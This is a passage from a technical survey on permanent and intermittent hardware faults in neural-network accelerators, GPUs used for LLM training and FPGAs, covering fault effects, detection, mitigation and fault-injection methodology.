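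Repeated errors can also add up. Each output in this layer is the sum of 18 passes down the column, one for each combination of nine filter positions and two groups of input channels. Suppose bit 16 of the partial sum is stuck at 1 where it leaves the faulty unit. This adds 65,536 to any partial sum between 0 and 65,535, where the bit should be 0, but does not change one between −65,536 and −1, where the bit is already 1. If nine of the 18 partial sums are in the first range and nine are in the second, the output is too large by 589,824. The errors cannot cancel out because they all have the same sign.

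The number of channels a fault can affect also depends on its location within the unit. If the broken part is the link that passes activations to the right, columns 38 to 255 all receive wrong inputs, and the fault can reach 436 of the 512 channels. An upset in an FPGA's configuration memory can behave much like a permanent fault, but only until something rewrites the bit.

### How few faulty units it takes

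The best-known early measurements come from Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*. They built a gate-level model of a 256×256 array like the one in Google's Tensor Processing Unit, held wires inside randomly chosen units at 0 or 1, and ran whole networks on the faulty array. They repeated each experiment ten times with the faults in different places.

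Four faulty units out of 65,536 reduced accuracy on TIMIT, a speech recognition dataset, from 74.13% to 39.69%. Zhang and colleagues explain that stuck wires often affect the high bits of a unit's output. With eight faulty units, many activations were far larger than they should have been.

Four units are 0.006% of the array, but they affect a much larger share of the network. Each hidden layer has 2,000 neurons, so each column computes seven or eight of them. Four faulty columns corrupt about 31 neurons, or 1.6% of the layer, and every neuron in the next layer uses those values. The final layer's outputs, one for each class, occupy 183 of the 256 columns, so four randomly placed faults will almost certainly hit at least one of them. If a stuck high bit makes one class's score very large, the network may choose that class for every input.

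These experiments covered only the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues left out memory, assuming ECC protects it, and control logic, because it takes up very little of the design. But faults in control logic can do more damage than its small area suggests. In the GPU that Tung and colleagues simulated, a control fault that caused silent errors often corrupted 20% to 75% of a streaming multiprocessor's output.

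### Bypassing the faulty units

To handle faults, Zhang and colleagues add a path around each multiply-and-add unit. When a unit is faulty, the partial sum skips it, which has the same effect as setting its weights to zero. They call this fault-aware pruning, after the common practice of removing unimportant weights from a network. Loading a zero into the faulty unit is not enough, because a stuck wire in the adder would still corrupt the sum. The bypass circuits add about 9% to the area.

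Bypassing a faulty unit helps greatly because a missing product usually causes a much smaller error than a stuck high bit. With the bypass, the handwritten-digit network (MNIST) and the TIMIT network lost almost no accuracy when 25% of the units were faulty. At 50%, bypassing alone was not enough, but retraining the remaining weights brought both networks close to their original accuracy.

AlexNet, a larger image classifier, was more sensitive to faults. Its accuracy fell markedly with bypassing alone, and still fell by 8% at a fault rate of 50% after retraining. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to their mapping, which assigns all the weights between one input channel and one output channel to the same unit, so a single fault removes the whole connection.

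Retraining AlexNet for 25 passes through the training data took about an hour. With 25% of units faulty, five passes worked nearly as well and took 12 minutes. But the retrained weights suit only one pattern of faults, so 1,000 chips with different faults would need 1,000 versions of the model.

Switching off whole columns would avoid retraining, but it can slow inference considerably. With four of the 256 columns off, a 512-channel layer needs three rounds instead of two. At a fault rate of 25%, practically every column would contain a faulty unit and have to be switched off.

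Fault rates this high are relevant to a manufacturer deciding whether to sell a badly damaged chip. *EPSILON* (2025) still uses them, testing stuck-at-1 faults at 10%, 30% and 50%. A single fault is a more realistic starting point for a chip that develops a defect during use, and Tyagi and colleagues assume one in their study of training.

### Computing with the fault still in place

In *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024) keep using the faulty unit and change the numbers that go through it. This requires no new circuits, so it could help a satellite whose hardware nobody can replace.

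They first measured the damage a permanent fault causes. In each simulation, they held one bit at 0 or 1 in a weight register, in a link that carries activations to the right, or in a link that carries partial sums down. They tested four image classifiers in FP32, FP16 and BF16, on arrays from 8×8 to 256×256.

Exponent bits stuck at 1 did the most harm. In the worst reported example for VGG16, a large image classifier, having the leading exponent bit stuck at 1 in a downward link reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Exponent bits stuck at 0 were mostly harmless, because normalised weights and activations are small and their leading exponent bit is usually 0 already. Mantissa errors also had little effect, except in the downward links.

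Ait Alama and colleagues chose a different remedy for each type of fault:

- **Exponent bit stuck at 0.** They scale the numbers down until the faulty bit should be 0 anyway, then scale the results back up. In FP32, if the second-highest exponent bit is stuck at 0, 1.25 becomes 1.25 × 2⁻⁶⁴, while 2.25 is unaffected. If all the numbers are smaller than 2⁻⁶⁴, that bit is always 0 and the fault never matters.
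- **Sign bit stuck in a downward link.** They scale the partial sums to between −1 and 1, then add 1 or −1 so that they all have the sign that the link imposes. Afterwards they subtract it again.
- **Sign bit stuck in a weight register.** They swap two rows of weights, and the matching activations, so that the faulty register gets a weight with the right sign. The order of the rows doesn't affect the sum. If no weight in the column has that sign, they reverse the signs of the whole column and then of its output.
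- **High mantissa bit stuck.** They fine-tune the network with the fault included in the simulation, so that the weights adapt to it.

Scaling and shifting restored the original accuracy in FP32 and came very close in the 16-bit formats. Fine-tuning helped LeNet in FP32 the most, raising its accuracy from about 57% to 63%, compared with 63.9% without a fault. VGG16 and AlexNet were sometimes more accurate than before the fault, so part of the improvement probably came from the extra training. The remedies increased running time by 17.8% on average.

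It is unclear whether these methods work for the most harmful faults. The paper's summary of methods lists no remedy for exponent bits stuck at 1, but the paper also describes VGG16's accuracy recovering from 0.1% to 72.7% after such a fault. Scaling is also limited when the faulty bit is one of the lowest exponent bits, because almost all the numbers then have to be smaller than the format can store at full precision, and some hardware rounds such numbers to zero.

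### Quantized networks

Integers have no exponent, so the largest error from one stuck bit is much smaller than in floating point. To test INT8 hardware, Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (*Late Breaking Result*, 2025) built a small version of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, on an FPGA. It had 64 multipliers, and extra logic could replace any multiplier's output with a constant. They ran ResNet-18, an image classifier with 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

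Accuracy fell as more multipliers were disabled, and by similar amounts whether their outputs were fixed at 0, 1 or −1. We would expect this because a product of two INT8 numbers can be as large as 16,384, so replacing it with any of these constants amounts to removing it. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of bypassing multipliers than of a stuck high bit.

The position of the fault also mattered, though with no clear pattern. In such a small array, each multiplier does about 1/64 of the work, compared with 1/65,536 in the array Zhang and colleagues simulated. A fault count from one design is therefore hard to apply to another unless the study also gives the array's size.

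Other work on quantized networks leaves out permanent faults. *AFarePart* (2025), for example, injects only transient bit flips, on the grounds that stuck-at defects should be addressed through the hardware's structure.

### Error patterns in a modern GPU

Tung and colleagues injected stuck-at faults into a gate-level model of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulation. They ran 63 small programs, mostly additions, multiplications and matrix products, and recorded 25,000 cases of silent corruption with about 600 million wrong values:

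| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| An ordinary but incorrect value | 48.31% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |

Fewer than 40% of the ordinary incorrect values differed from the right answer in just one bit. Exponent bits were the least likely to be wrong, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the exponent's simpler circuits. The exponent faults that ruined VGG16 may therefore be rarer than faults in other bits, and a study that gives every bit the same weight could overstate their importance.

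Wrong values on the GPU also recurred at regular intervals, such as every 4, 8 or 16 addresses, because groups of threads share hardware. This resembles the way the systolic array corrupted every 256th channel. Software that injects errors at random positions would not reproduce this pattern.

Many of the zeros appeared because a control fault stopped the program from writing a result, and the output memory had contained zeros from the start. In a real network, the same memory might hold old values from another layer, so the share of zeros could be different. The table also counts wrong values rather than faults, so a fault that corrupts a million values has a million times the weight of one that corrupts a single value.

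### Transformers

There is little direct evidence about how permanent faults affect transformers, the networks behind large language models, during inference. Tyagi and colleagues compare five studies of faults in language models, including their own. The two that cover inference inject only transient faults. *ReaLM* (2025), another inference study, leaves out permanent errors because they are relatively easy to detect and do not need correcting while the model runs.

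The mapping could make the effect serious. Many transformers represent each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. If the list has 4,096 numbers, a faulty column in a 256-column array corrupts the same 16 of them in layer after layer, for every token. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* also reports that parts of a language model followed by normalisation are much less resilient to errors. Normalisation divides the whole list by its overall size, so one enormous number can shrink all the others almost to zero.

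*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) comes closer to testing a bypass by training transformers for hardware that detects its own arithmetic errors and drops the affected products. But its faults hit blocks of products independently and at random, while a permanent fault would always remove the same ones. A network that tolerates random faults may still depend heavily on a few of the weights that a broken unit would remove.

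### Finding the fault before fixing it

A common defence against transient errors is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. On a unit with a stuck wire, the second run gives the same wrong answer as the first, so the comparison misses the error. Voting among three runs fails for the same reason. A checksum may detect the error, but repeating the work on the same unit won't correct it. ECC can correct a single stuck bit in memory on every read, but one more upset in the same word produces a double error.

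Repeating a computation works better if the second run uses different hardware. If the second run shifts every channel one column to the right, a faulty column 37 computes channel 37 in the first run and channel 36 in the second, so the results disagree for both channels. Column 37 is the only column that computed both, which identifies it as the faulty one.

Bypassing a single unit also requires knowing its row. A test that feeds the same number into every row cannot identify the row, because the column adds the products together. *FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) solves this for weight registers by giving each row a different input, with no two inputs sharing a common factor.

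In the paper's example, a column has four weights, all equal to 7, and receives the inputs 7, 5, 3 and 2, so it should output 119. A stuck bit turns the second weight into 3, and the output is 99. The difference of −20 must equal the error in one weight multiplied by that row's input. This rules out the rows with inputs 7 and 3, because −20 isn't a multiple of either. In the row with input 2, the weight would have to be wrong by 10, which is more than the method's limit of 7 for 4-bit numbers. The fault must therefore be in the second row, where the weight is too small by 4.

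INT8 has only 31 suitable inputs, so an array with 256 rows needs two tests. Each row gets a different pair of inputs, and the ratio of the two output errors identifies the faulty row. In INT16, one test identifies the row in more than 99% of cases. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues confirmed the predicted success rates in simulation with weights from a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each test adds at most two clock cycles.

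The method assumes that each column has no more than one faulty register, and it doesn't cover faults in multipliers or links. A stuck bit can't be detected if the test weight has the same value in that position, so the tester should load both all 0s and all 1s. The method also rejects any error above 127, but a stuck sign bit changes an INT8 weight by 128, so the limit should be raised to 128.

Both products and proposed designs detect faulty parts and then replace them. According to NVIDIA, its GPUs since the Ampere generation have spare rows of memory that replace rows known to be failing. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposed transformer accelerator with 31 billion multiply-and-add units, uses spare columns to test for faulty columns and replace them during inference. In *Hamun* (2025), an accelerator built from resistive memory detects worn-out cells when it writes to them, estimates the loss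 of accuracy, and retires the column only if the loss is too large.

### Measuring accuracy over many fault positions

A study of permanent faults can follow these steps:

1. Locate the fault if the chip is a real one. In a simulation, choose a unit, a part of it, a bit and a stuck value. Tyagi and colleagues sample faults in proportion to the silicon area of each part, which gives large units the weight they would have in a real chip.
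2. Use the accelerator's mapping to list the weights and channels that go through the faulty part in every layer.
3. Apply the fault every time the network uses that part. For a bit stuck at 1, set the bit to 1 whatever it was before. Flipping it instead would create errors in numbers that the real fault leaves alone.
4. Run the whole test set and record the accuracy.
5. Repeat with many other fault positions, using the same images each time.
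6. Repeat with the proposed remedy, on the same faults.

The results should include the lowest accuracy and the share of fault positions that push accuracy below an acceptable limit, as well as the mean. Suppose 97 of 100 fault positions leave accuracy at 75% and three reduce it to 10%. The mean is 73%, which looks harmless, but a chip with a fault in one of those three positions is useless as a classifier.

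A small random sample of fault positions can easily miss the rare severe ones. If 1% of positions are severe, ten random trials have a 90% chance of missing all of them, while 300 trials have a 5% chance. At the speed of Masar and colleagues' FPGA, testing 300 faults with 10,000 images each would take just under four hours. Testing every stuck bit in the weight registers of a 256×256 INT8 array would require more than a million faults, so it makes sense to sample high bits and the columns that compute the final scores more heavily, then correct for the uneven sampling when calculating the mean. Using more images per fault makes each accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't reveal severe positions that the study hasn't tested.

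## Testing training on hardware with permanent or intermittent faults

A defect in a chip used for training can change the network's weights, and the damage remains when the network later runs on healthy hardware. A defective chip that only runs a finished network gives wrong answers but leaves the weights intact.

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the network processes some examples and the software computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. A backward pass then computes each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. In data-parallel training, N GPUs do this on different examples and average their gradients, g₁ to g_N. An optimizer then changes the weights. In its simplest form, with a learning rate η:

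new weight = old weight − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N

Suppose a particle strike adds an error e to one GPU's gradient in a single step. This shifts the weight by an extra η · e ÷ N, where η is the learning rate and N is the number of GPUs, and later gradients tend to pull it back. A defect that adds e in a tenth of all steps pushes the weight in the same direction 1,000 times in 10,000 steps. Later gradients counteract these errors too, but they fully offset them only once the weight has moved away from its best value. Every GPU receives the averaged gradient, so one faulty chip biases the weights on all of them.

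### How often large training runs meet silent errors

Google's *Gemini* (2023) estimates that silent data corruption (SDC) would affect the training of its models every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions to SDC in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's system repeated about 0.25% of training steps because their metrics looked suspicious, and that 6% of these repeats revealed hardware corruption. The system therefore detected corruption in about one step in 6,700, not counting errors that raised no suspicion.

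The most detailed figures come from ByteDance's *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure. The team could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it occurred, so the causes were lasting defects rather than particle strikes.

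Most of these defects cause errors only some of the time. In one case, only one of 50 identical training runs on a faulty GPU had a different loss. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed the workloads that had exposed defective GPUs at the same company. Some GPUs failed on every replay and others on about one in 100 million. Of the 23 defective GPUs, only a quarter showed errors before deployment, and 40% first showed them after about a year.

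### How LLM-PRISM simulates a faulty GPU

Researchers can't get a GPU with a chosen defect, so Tyagi and colleagues built a software substitute, LLM-PRISM. They injected stuck-at faults into the RTL model of NVIDIA's H100 GPU as it reran calculations recorded from real training. This produced more than 6,000 error signatures, which record the wrong bits, the size of the error and the pattern of affected values. One tensor-core fault flipped the same bit in 3×3 patches of a matrix, and a cache fault corrupted an entire row. In the training experiments, they used only faults that got past the chip's error protection.

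They then replayed the errors during training on real H100s. Seven parameters describe each fault:

| Parameter | What it sets | During a run |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | which GPU is faulty | fixed |
| Layer | which part of the network the error hits | redrawn |
| Training phase | whether it hits a layer's outputs, the gradients of its inputs or the gradients of its weights | redrawn |
| Fault checkpoint | the step at which the fault begins | fixed |
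| Error rate, r | the chance that the fault acts in a given step | fixed |
| Fault density | the share of values in a block that go wrong | redrawn |
| Bit-flip profile | which bits flip, and how many | redrawn |

At r = 1, the fault acts in every step, like a stuck wire whose value always affects the result. At r = 0.01, it acts in about one step in 100, like an intermittent fault.

Redrawing the layer is realistic because one GPU computes many layers, but redrawing the bits is less realistic because a stuck wire in a multiplier tends to corrupt the same bits each time. Varied errors are more likely to cancel out, so the method may understate the steady bias that makes permanent faults different. It also gives single-bit flips extra weight, although Tung and colleagues found that most of the ordinary wrong values in their GPU model had several wrong bits.

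The team trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) 4,681 times and GPT-2 Medium (355 million) 2,983 times, for a total of 7,664 runs. Each run used 16 GPUs and the WikiText dataset. The runs took about 11,500 hours in total, an average of an hour and a half each.

### Four ways a run can go wrong

Low-precision training usually includes a check for "not a number" (NaN) or infinity in the loss. The software multiplies the loss by a scale factor so that small gradients don't round to zero. If the loss becomes NaN or infinite, it skips the weight update and halves the factor. Tyagi and colleagues saw four kinds of failure, only some of which trigger this check:

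- Spike-and-recover: occasional NaNs make the software skip a few updates, and the loss returns to normal.
- Spike-and-degrade: NaNs become so frequent that the scale factor collapses. The optimizer skips many steps, and the loss rises.
- Silent degradation: the errors stay finite and the run finishes without an alarm, but with a higher loss.
- Gradual drift: small errors, mostly in the backward pass, move the weights while the loss looks normal.

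They counted a run as unchanged if its final perplexity was within 1% of the fault-free value of 28.54, since healthy runs varied by up to 1%. Across both models and all three number formats, 57% to 76% of runs met this test. For GPT-2 Small, the results were:

| Format | Crashed | Finished with changed perplexity | Finished unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 72.3% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% | 66.8% |
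| FP8 (8-bit floating point) | 41.9% | 0.5% | 57.6% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format and FP16 the least, but this holds only for the spread of final perplexity among runs that didn't crash. FP8 runs crashed two and a half times as often as FP16 runs, and FP8 had the fewest runs that finished unchanged. FP8 is the better choice only for someone who considers a silently corrupted model much worse than a crashed run.

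The paper's explanation for the crashes, that lower-precision formats have a narrower range and so faults overflow more easily, also doesn't fit BF16, which has a far wider range than FP16. A more likely reason is that flipping the leading exponent bit can produce a far larger number in BF16 than in FP16, and that larger number is much closer to overflowing in the next calculation, though this doesn't explain FP8's behavior.

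Perplexity did not change measurably at error rates up to 0.01 and began to worsen at 0.05. In FP16 at a rate of 1, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as without a fault, but the 95th percentile was 192.4, so a few test runs could easily have missed the high values.

The percentages in the table combine runs at several chosen rates, so 41.9% is not the probability that a real defect crashes an FP8 run. Tyagi and colleagues expect most real defects to act rarely, and a sweep with more low rates would have produced fewer crashes.

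The effect of a fault also depended on the training phase in which it occurred. Faults in layer outputs and input gradients crashed about 60% of runs in the worst conditions, while faults in weight gradients did little harm. The paper attributes this to averaging, which divides an error in a weight gradient by 16. That can't be the whole reason, because in data-parallel training the other errors also reach the weights through averaged gradients. But those errors pass through more layers first and can spread or become NaN, which averaging does not remove.

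### What NaN checks miss

Crashes were the main kind of failure in FP16 at rates of 0.05 and above without the check, which allowed most of the affected runs to recover. But the check reacts only to NaN and infinity. Some FP16 runs that finished had a perplexity up to 600% above normal, and the check reduced these extremes but did not remove them.

It also misses errors on real hardware. Fifteen of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found did not show up as training failures. Zheng and colleagues tested a broader alarm based on the loss and the overall size of the gradients, which caught only 25% of their defective GPUs. When they injected errors, the loss revealed 16% of the errors, after an average of 127 steps. By then, a saved copy of the model may already contain the damage.

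Skipping training steps that produce NaNs may not be enough to prevent divergence. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) skipped every such step when training on one faulty machine, but training still diverged after 1,500 steps. Very large but finite gradients had continued to damage the model.

### Training on real faulty machines

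Ma and colleagues used machines with real faults, so they did not have to invent realistic ones. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption (SDC), and trained the same model on each one and on a healthy machine. Their software made every calculation repeatable to the last bit, so any difference in the results came from the faulty hardware.

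On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values from the forward pass of the attention layers were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large or too small. Even so, the error in the gradients did not exceed 5.1% of their overall size in any step.

During pre-training, the loss looked the same on all the machines while the weights drifted apart. In LLM-PRISM, the weights also drifted, including at an error rate of 0.01, where perplexity was unchanged. But drift alone is weak evidence of harm. Ma and colleagues found that the weights moved apart at similar speeds on most machines, despite very different error rates. They concluded that the errors mainly set training on a different path, which can lead to an equally good model.

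Tests of the finished model are more informative, provided they include a healthy control. When the team fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions, most faulty machines changed at most 6.2% of its answers on the CosmosQA dataset. A healthy machine that received the examples in a different order changed 6.7%. One faulty machine produced a model with zero accuracy because the loss spiked too close to the end of the run to recover.

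Tyagi and colleagues report that GPT-2 Medium lost accuracy on two language tests even after training runs that recovered or that drifted with normal perplexity. This suggests that faults can harm a model even when its loss looks normal, but fault-free runs with different random seeds would show how much of the drop is ordinary variation.

Tests on real faulty machines can be biased too. In each of these runs, the faulty machine did all the work, so no healthy machines diluted its errors. Close monitoring can also hide a fault. One machine made errors in every step under light monitoring but very few when the team compared each layer's results, probably because the comparisons left the chip less busy. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect on two GPUs.

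### Controlled injection during training

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) simulated intermittent faults in matrix-multiply instructions on one GPU. They flipped a bit in an input register just before the instruction ran and restored it afterwards. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect, and faults in the backward pass caused most of the harm.

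They then varied how often one of the most damaging faults occurred during 1,000 steps of training a 60-million-parameter model. The fault-free loss was 4.30:

| Steps with a fault | Final loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 | none measurable |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 | 60% |
| Every step | 7.38 | about 22 times as high |

The effect appears at a slightly lower rate than in LLM-PRISM. This is unsurprising because Altenbernd and colleagues chose a sensitive bit and used only one GPU, so there was no averaging across GPUs.

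They also found a flaw in gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks all the gradients when their combined size is above a limit:

clipped gradient = gradient × limit ÷ combined size

If the combined size of the gradients is infinite, the formula turns every finite gradient into zero. This can happen even when no single gradient is infinite, because the calculation squares each one, and squaring a value above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflows in FP32. The optimizer then updates the weights using only the information it has stored from earlier gradients. In a large cluster, one bad value could waste a whole step of work by thousands of GPUs.

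The proposed remedy is to repeat a training step when the size of the weight updates jumps suddenly. With faults about once every 100 steps, this restored the normal loss in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and slowed training by about 1%. However, the experiments switched the fault off during the repeat, whereas a hard permanent fault would still be present.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied only transient errors in *TrainSDC*, but their results show that the size of a loss spike can be a misleading guide to a fault's lasting effect. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws on the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest lasting change among forward-pass faults. Faults in most other parts caused bigger spikes that faded. When each injection corrupted 10 values, a NaN check made no difference to the final loss.

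Their protection for the backward pass uses the fact that flipping an exponent bit enlarges a number if the bit is 0 and shrinks it if the bit is 1. A BF16 gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent field 01101011. Flipping the fourth digit from the left makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. If the software first multiplies the gradient by 2¹⁵, the field becomes 01111010, and the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller. The software divides the gradient by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. The leading exponent bit is still 0 after scaling, so scaling does not protect against a flip in that bit.

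Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and compare the results. This duplication and a check on the other forward-pass results together slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. The duplication could also catch an intermittent fault that acts in only one of the two computations.

### From GPT-2 to frontier training

A small model may not trigger a defect. One of the 12 faulty machines that Pei and colleagues used made no errors when the hidden size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) was 1,024, as in GPT-2 Medium, but made errors at 2,048. Another made none at 2,304 and produced NaNs at 6,144. LLM-PRISM avoids this problem by setting the error rate directly, so it can show what happens at a given rate, but not what rate a defect would have in a much larger model.

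The effect of a fault also depends on the learning rate and on when the fault begins. With a low learning rate, none of the 12 machines raised the final loss by more than 0.17%. With a rate ten times higher, five did clearly worse than the healthy machine, and training diverged on one of them. When training at the high rate started from a healthy model saved after 2,000 steps, the largest increase was only 0.05%. This supports the finding in LLM-PRISM that early faults do more damage. That finding is hard to interpret on its own because a fault that starts earlier also lasts longer.

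The effect of a hardware fault can also depend on the dataset. In fine-tuning tests by Ma and colleagues, some faulty machines caused loss spikes on CosmosQA but none on OpenbookQA, another question-answering dataset. Tests on WikiText alone can't show how common such differences are.

A larger cluster could make some failures milder but not others. Averaging over 16,000 GPUs shrinks a moderate error 1,000 times more than averaging over 16, but a single NaN still makes the whole average NaN. So even if all four failure modes in LLM-PRISM occur on a larger cluster, their proportions will probably differ.

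The assumption of one fault at a time suits a small cluster much better than a large one. At the rate Lei and colleagues observed, one faulty GPU per 2.7 million GPU-hours, a group of 16 would go about 19 years between defects. A 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs would encounter about eight. The rate fell during their study as they removed faulty GPUs, so a well-screened cluster may do better. If nobody finds and removes the faulty GPUs, several defects could act at once, so a study of frontier training should test that case too.

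## Injecting faults into FPGA accelerators

Software can rewrite an FPGA's circuit, so a researcher can introduce a chosen defect in seconds. Whether the test is realistic depends on what the FPGA is used for.

### The FPGA as product and as emulator

Some accelerators are deployed on FPGAs, often in satellites, so the deployed hardware includes the FPGA's configuration memory. Antunes and Podobas (2026), in *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions*, explain that this memory holds the vast majority of an FPGA's stored bits, so upsets there are the main cause of failure under radiation.

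Other teams use an FPGA to imitate a custom chip before anyone manufactures it, because the FPGA runs far faster than a simulation. The chip will have fixed wiring and no configuration memory, so flipping configuration bits would test a weakness it doesn't have. These teams should inject faults into the design's own flip-flops, memories and signals, usually through a little extra logic. In their NVDLA emulator, Masar and colleagues needed only 18 more lookup tables to force a fixed error onto chosen multipliers. Letting software set the error value increased the number of lookup tables by 0.71% and flip-flops by 0.31%.

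Configuration upsets also interfere with beam tests that use an FPGA as a stand-in for a custom chip. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) avoided them by using a flash-based FPGA, whose configuration cells are largely immune. They tested ODIN, an open design for a spiking neural network, in which neurons communicate by brief pulses. At ChipIr they counted 492 flips in 262,144 bits of weight memory, a cross section of 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm², or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit. When they injected flips at the measured rate in simulation, accuracy mostly declined gradually. In the beam, however, accuracy dropped suddenly in two of six four-hour runs, which they think may be due to faults outside the weight memory. The per-bit cross section is also specific to that FPGA's memory cells and would have to be measured separately for a custom chip.

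### How one bit changes a circuit

A lookup table is a small memory used in place of logic gates. Its inputs form an address, and the bit stored at that address is the output. A table that computes one digit of a binary sum has three inputs (two digits and a carry), so it stores eight bits. Suppose the table computes bit 5 of a running total, and a particle flips the entry for three 0s from 0 to 1. The total is now too large by 32 whenever all three inputs are 0. The other seven combinations still give the right answer, so the fault may show up on one image and not on the next.

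Configuration bits also control the wiring. Wires meet in switch boxes, where each possible connection has a switch, and an upset can cut a wire, join two wires or attach an unused one. If an affected wire carries an address bit or a control signal, every word that depends on it may be wrong. A single upset can therefore corrupt many bits in many results, and it keeps doing so until something rewrites the configuration.

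Scrubbing works on configuration memory as it does on data memory. Blind scrubbing writes a correct copy over the memory on a schedule, while readback scrubbing reads the memory first and corrects the errors it finds. *Never-Stopping Inference* (Vacca, Cora and Sterpone, 2026) points out that scrubbing takes milliseconds while accelerators work in nanoseconds. At 100 MHz, a small network that needs 235 clock cycles per image takes 2.35 microseconds to classify each one. If the scrubber takes 10 milliseconds to reach the faulty bit, the circuit can classify over 4,000 images in that time.

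Scrubbing doesn't repair data that the faulty circuit has already written. A control circuit that has entered an invalid state can stay stuck even after scrubbing corrects the configuration, and then needs a reset.

Configuration upsets last, so Buccellato and colleagues also suggest using them to imitate permanent defects. This works for individual defects, such as a broken connection, but it doesn't give a realistic mix of defects for a custom chip, because many of the injected faults would be in programmable switches that the chip doesn't contain.

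### Selecting essential bits

Most designs leave much of the configuration memory unused. AMD's design software lists the "essential" bits, the ones associated with the circuit, and researchers usually inject only into those. In *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2021), the regions that held the accelerator contained 10.2 million configuration bits, of which 1.94 million, or 19%, were essential.

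Not every essential bit is critical. Only 6.27% of the essential bits that Souvatzoglou and colleagues tested affected the output. If the non-essential bits are harmless, that is about 1.2% of all the bits in those regions. Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check which total each percentage refers to. Tuzov, de Andrés and colleagues report in *BAFFI* that most injection tools treat the vendor's list of essential bits as a black box, and that few can filter it further.

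### The injection procedure

A campaign can follow these steps:

1. Place each layer in its own region of the FPGA, so that the address of a bit shows which layer it belongs to.
2. Run the test images without a fault and save the outputs.
3. Draw a random sample of essential bits.
4. Read the frame that contains the chosen bit (a frame is the smallest block of configuration memory that the hardware can read or write), invert the bit, and write the frame back.
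5. Run the test images, with a time limit to catch hangs.
6. Record the fault as masked, a tolerable silent data corruption (SDC), a critical SDC, or a detected unrecoverable error (DUE).
7. Write back the original frame and reset the accelerator. After a crash, reload the whole device.
8. Read the frame again and repeat a fault-free run. If either result differs from the saved copy, reload the device before the next injection.

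Without the last step, a failed repair can make one fault look like several.

An internal configuration port lets circuits on the FPGA rewrite the configuration while the rest of the device keeps running. In *Reliability Testing of SRAM-Based FPGA Designs through Fault Injection*, Aranda, Garcia-Espinosa and Ramírez injected faults through AMD's Soft Error Mitigation (SEM) controller, which normally finds and corrects upsets. An injector built this way occupies the same configuration memory as the design, so the sample of bits to flip should exclude the injector's own. Souvatzoglou and colleagues used an external debugging port instead. Buccellato and colleagues altered the configuration file and reloaded the device for every fault, which is slow but guarantees a clean start.

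An injected fault has to reach the running circuit. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026), which proposes a self-repairing accelerator, corrupts the data read back from the FPGA rather than the FPGA itself. This tests whether the software detects a difference between two copies, but it cannot show how often a fault changes an answer, or whether the repair works on a circuit that has been computing wrongly.

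### Flip-flops and block RAM

The configuration also contains positions for the contents of flip-flops and block RAM, the FPGA's on-chip data memory. The running design changes these values constantly, so injection tools normally skip them, and a study has to cover them separately.

Souvatzoglou and colleagues tested the flip-flops in simulation. They flipped each of the 6,462 flip-flops in each of the 235 clock cycles of one classification, about 1.5 million faults in all. Their network classified handwritten digits with weights and activations of one bit each and was about 93% accurate:

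| Injected into | Faults | Tolerable SDC | Critical SDC | Crash (DUE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential configuration bits | 194,031 | 4.98% | 0.23% | 1.06% |
| Flip-flops | 1,518,570 | 2.69% | 0.12% | 2.25% |

The design has 300 times as many essential configuration bits as flip-flops. If every bit were equally likely to be upset, the configuration memory would cause nearly 600 times as many critical errors as the flip-flops, even though the two critical percentages look similar.

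Upsets in one 32-bit register caused most of the critical errors from the first layer's flip-flops. The layer uses this register to build the memory addresses of its weights, so an upset there makes the network use the wrong weights. Excluding these errors, the layer's critical share would fall from 0.45% to 0.04%. Protecting the register's 32 flip-flops would take very few resources, but injecting faults only into weights and activations would not reveal the problem.

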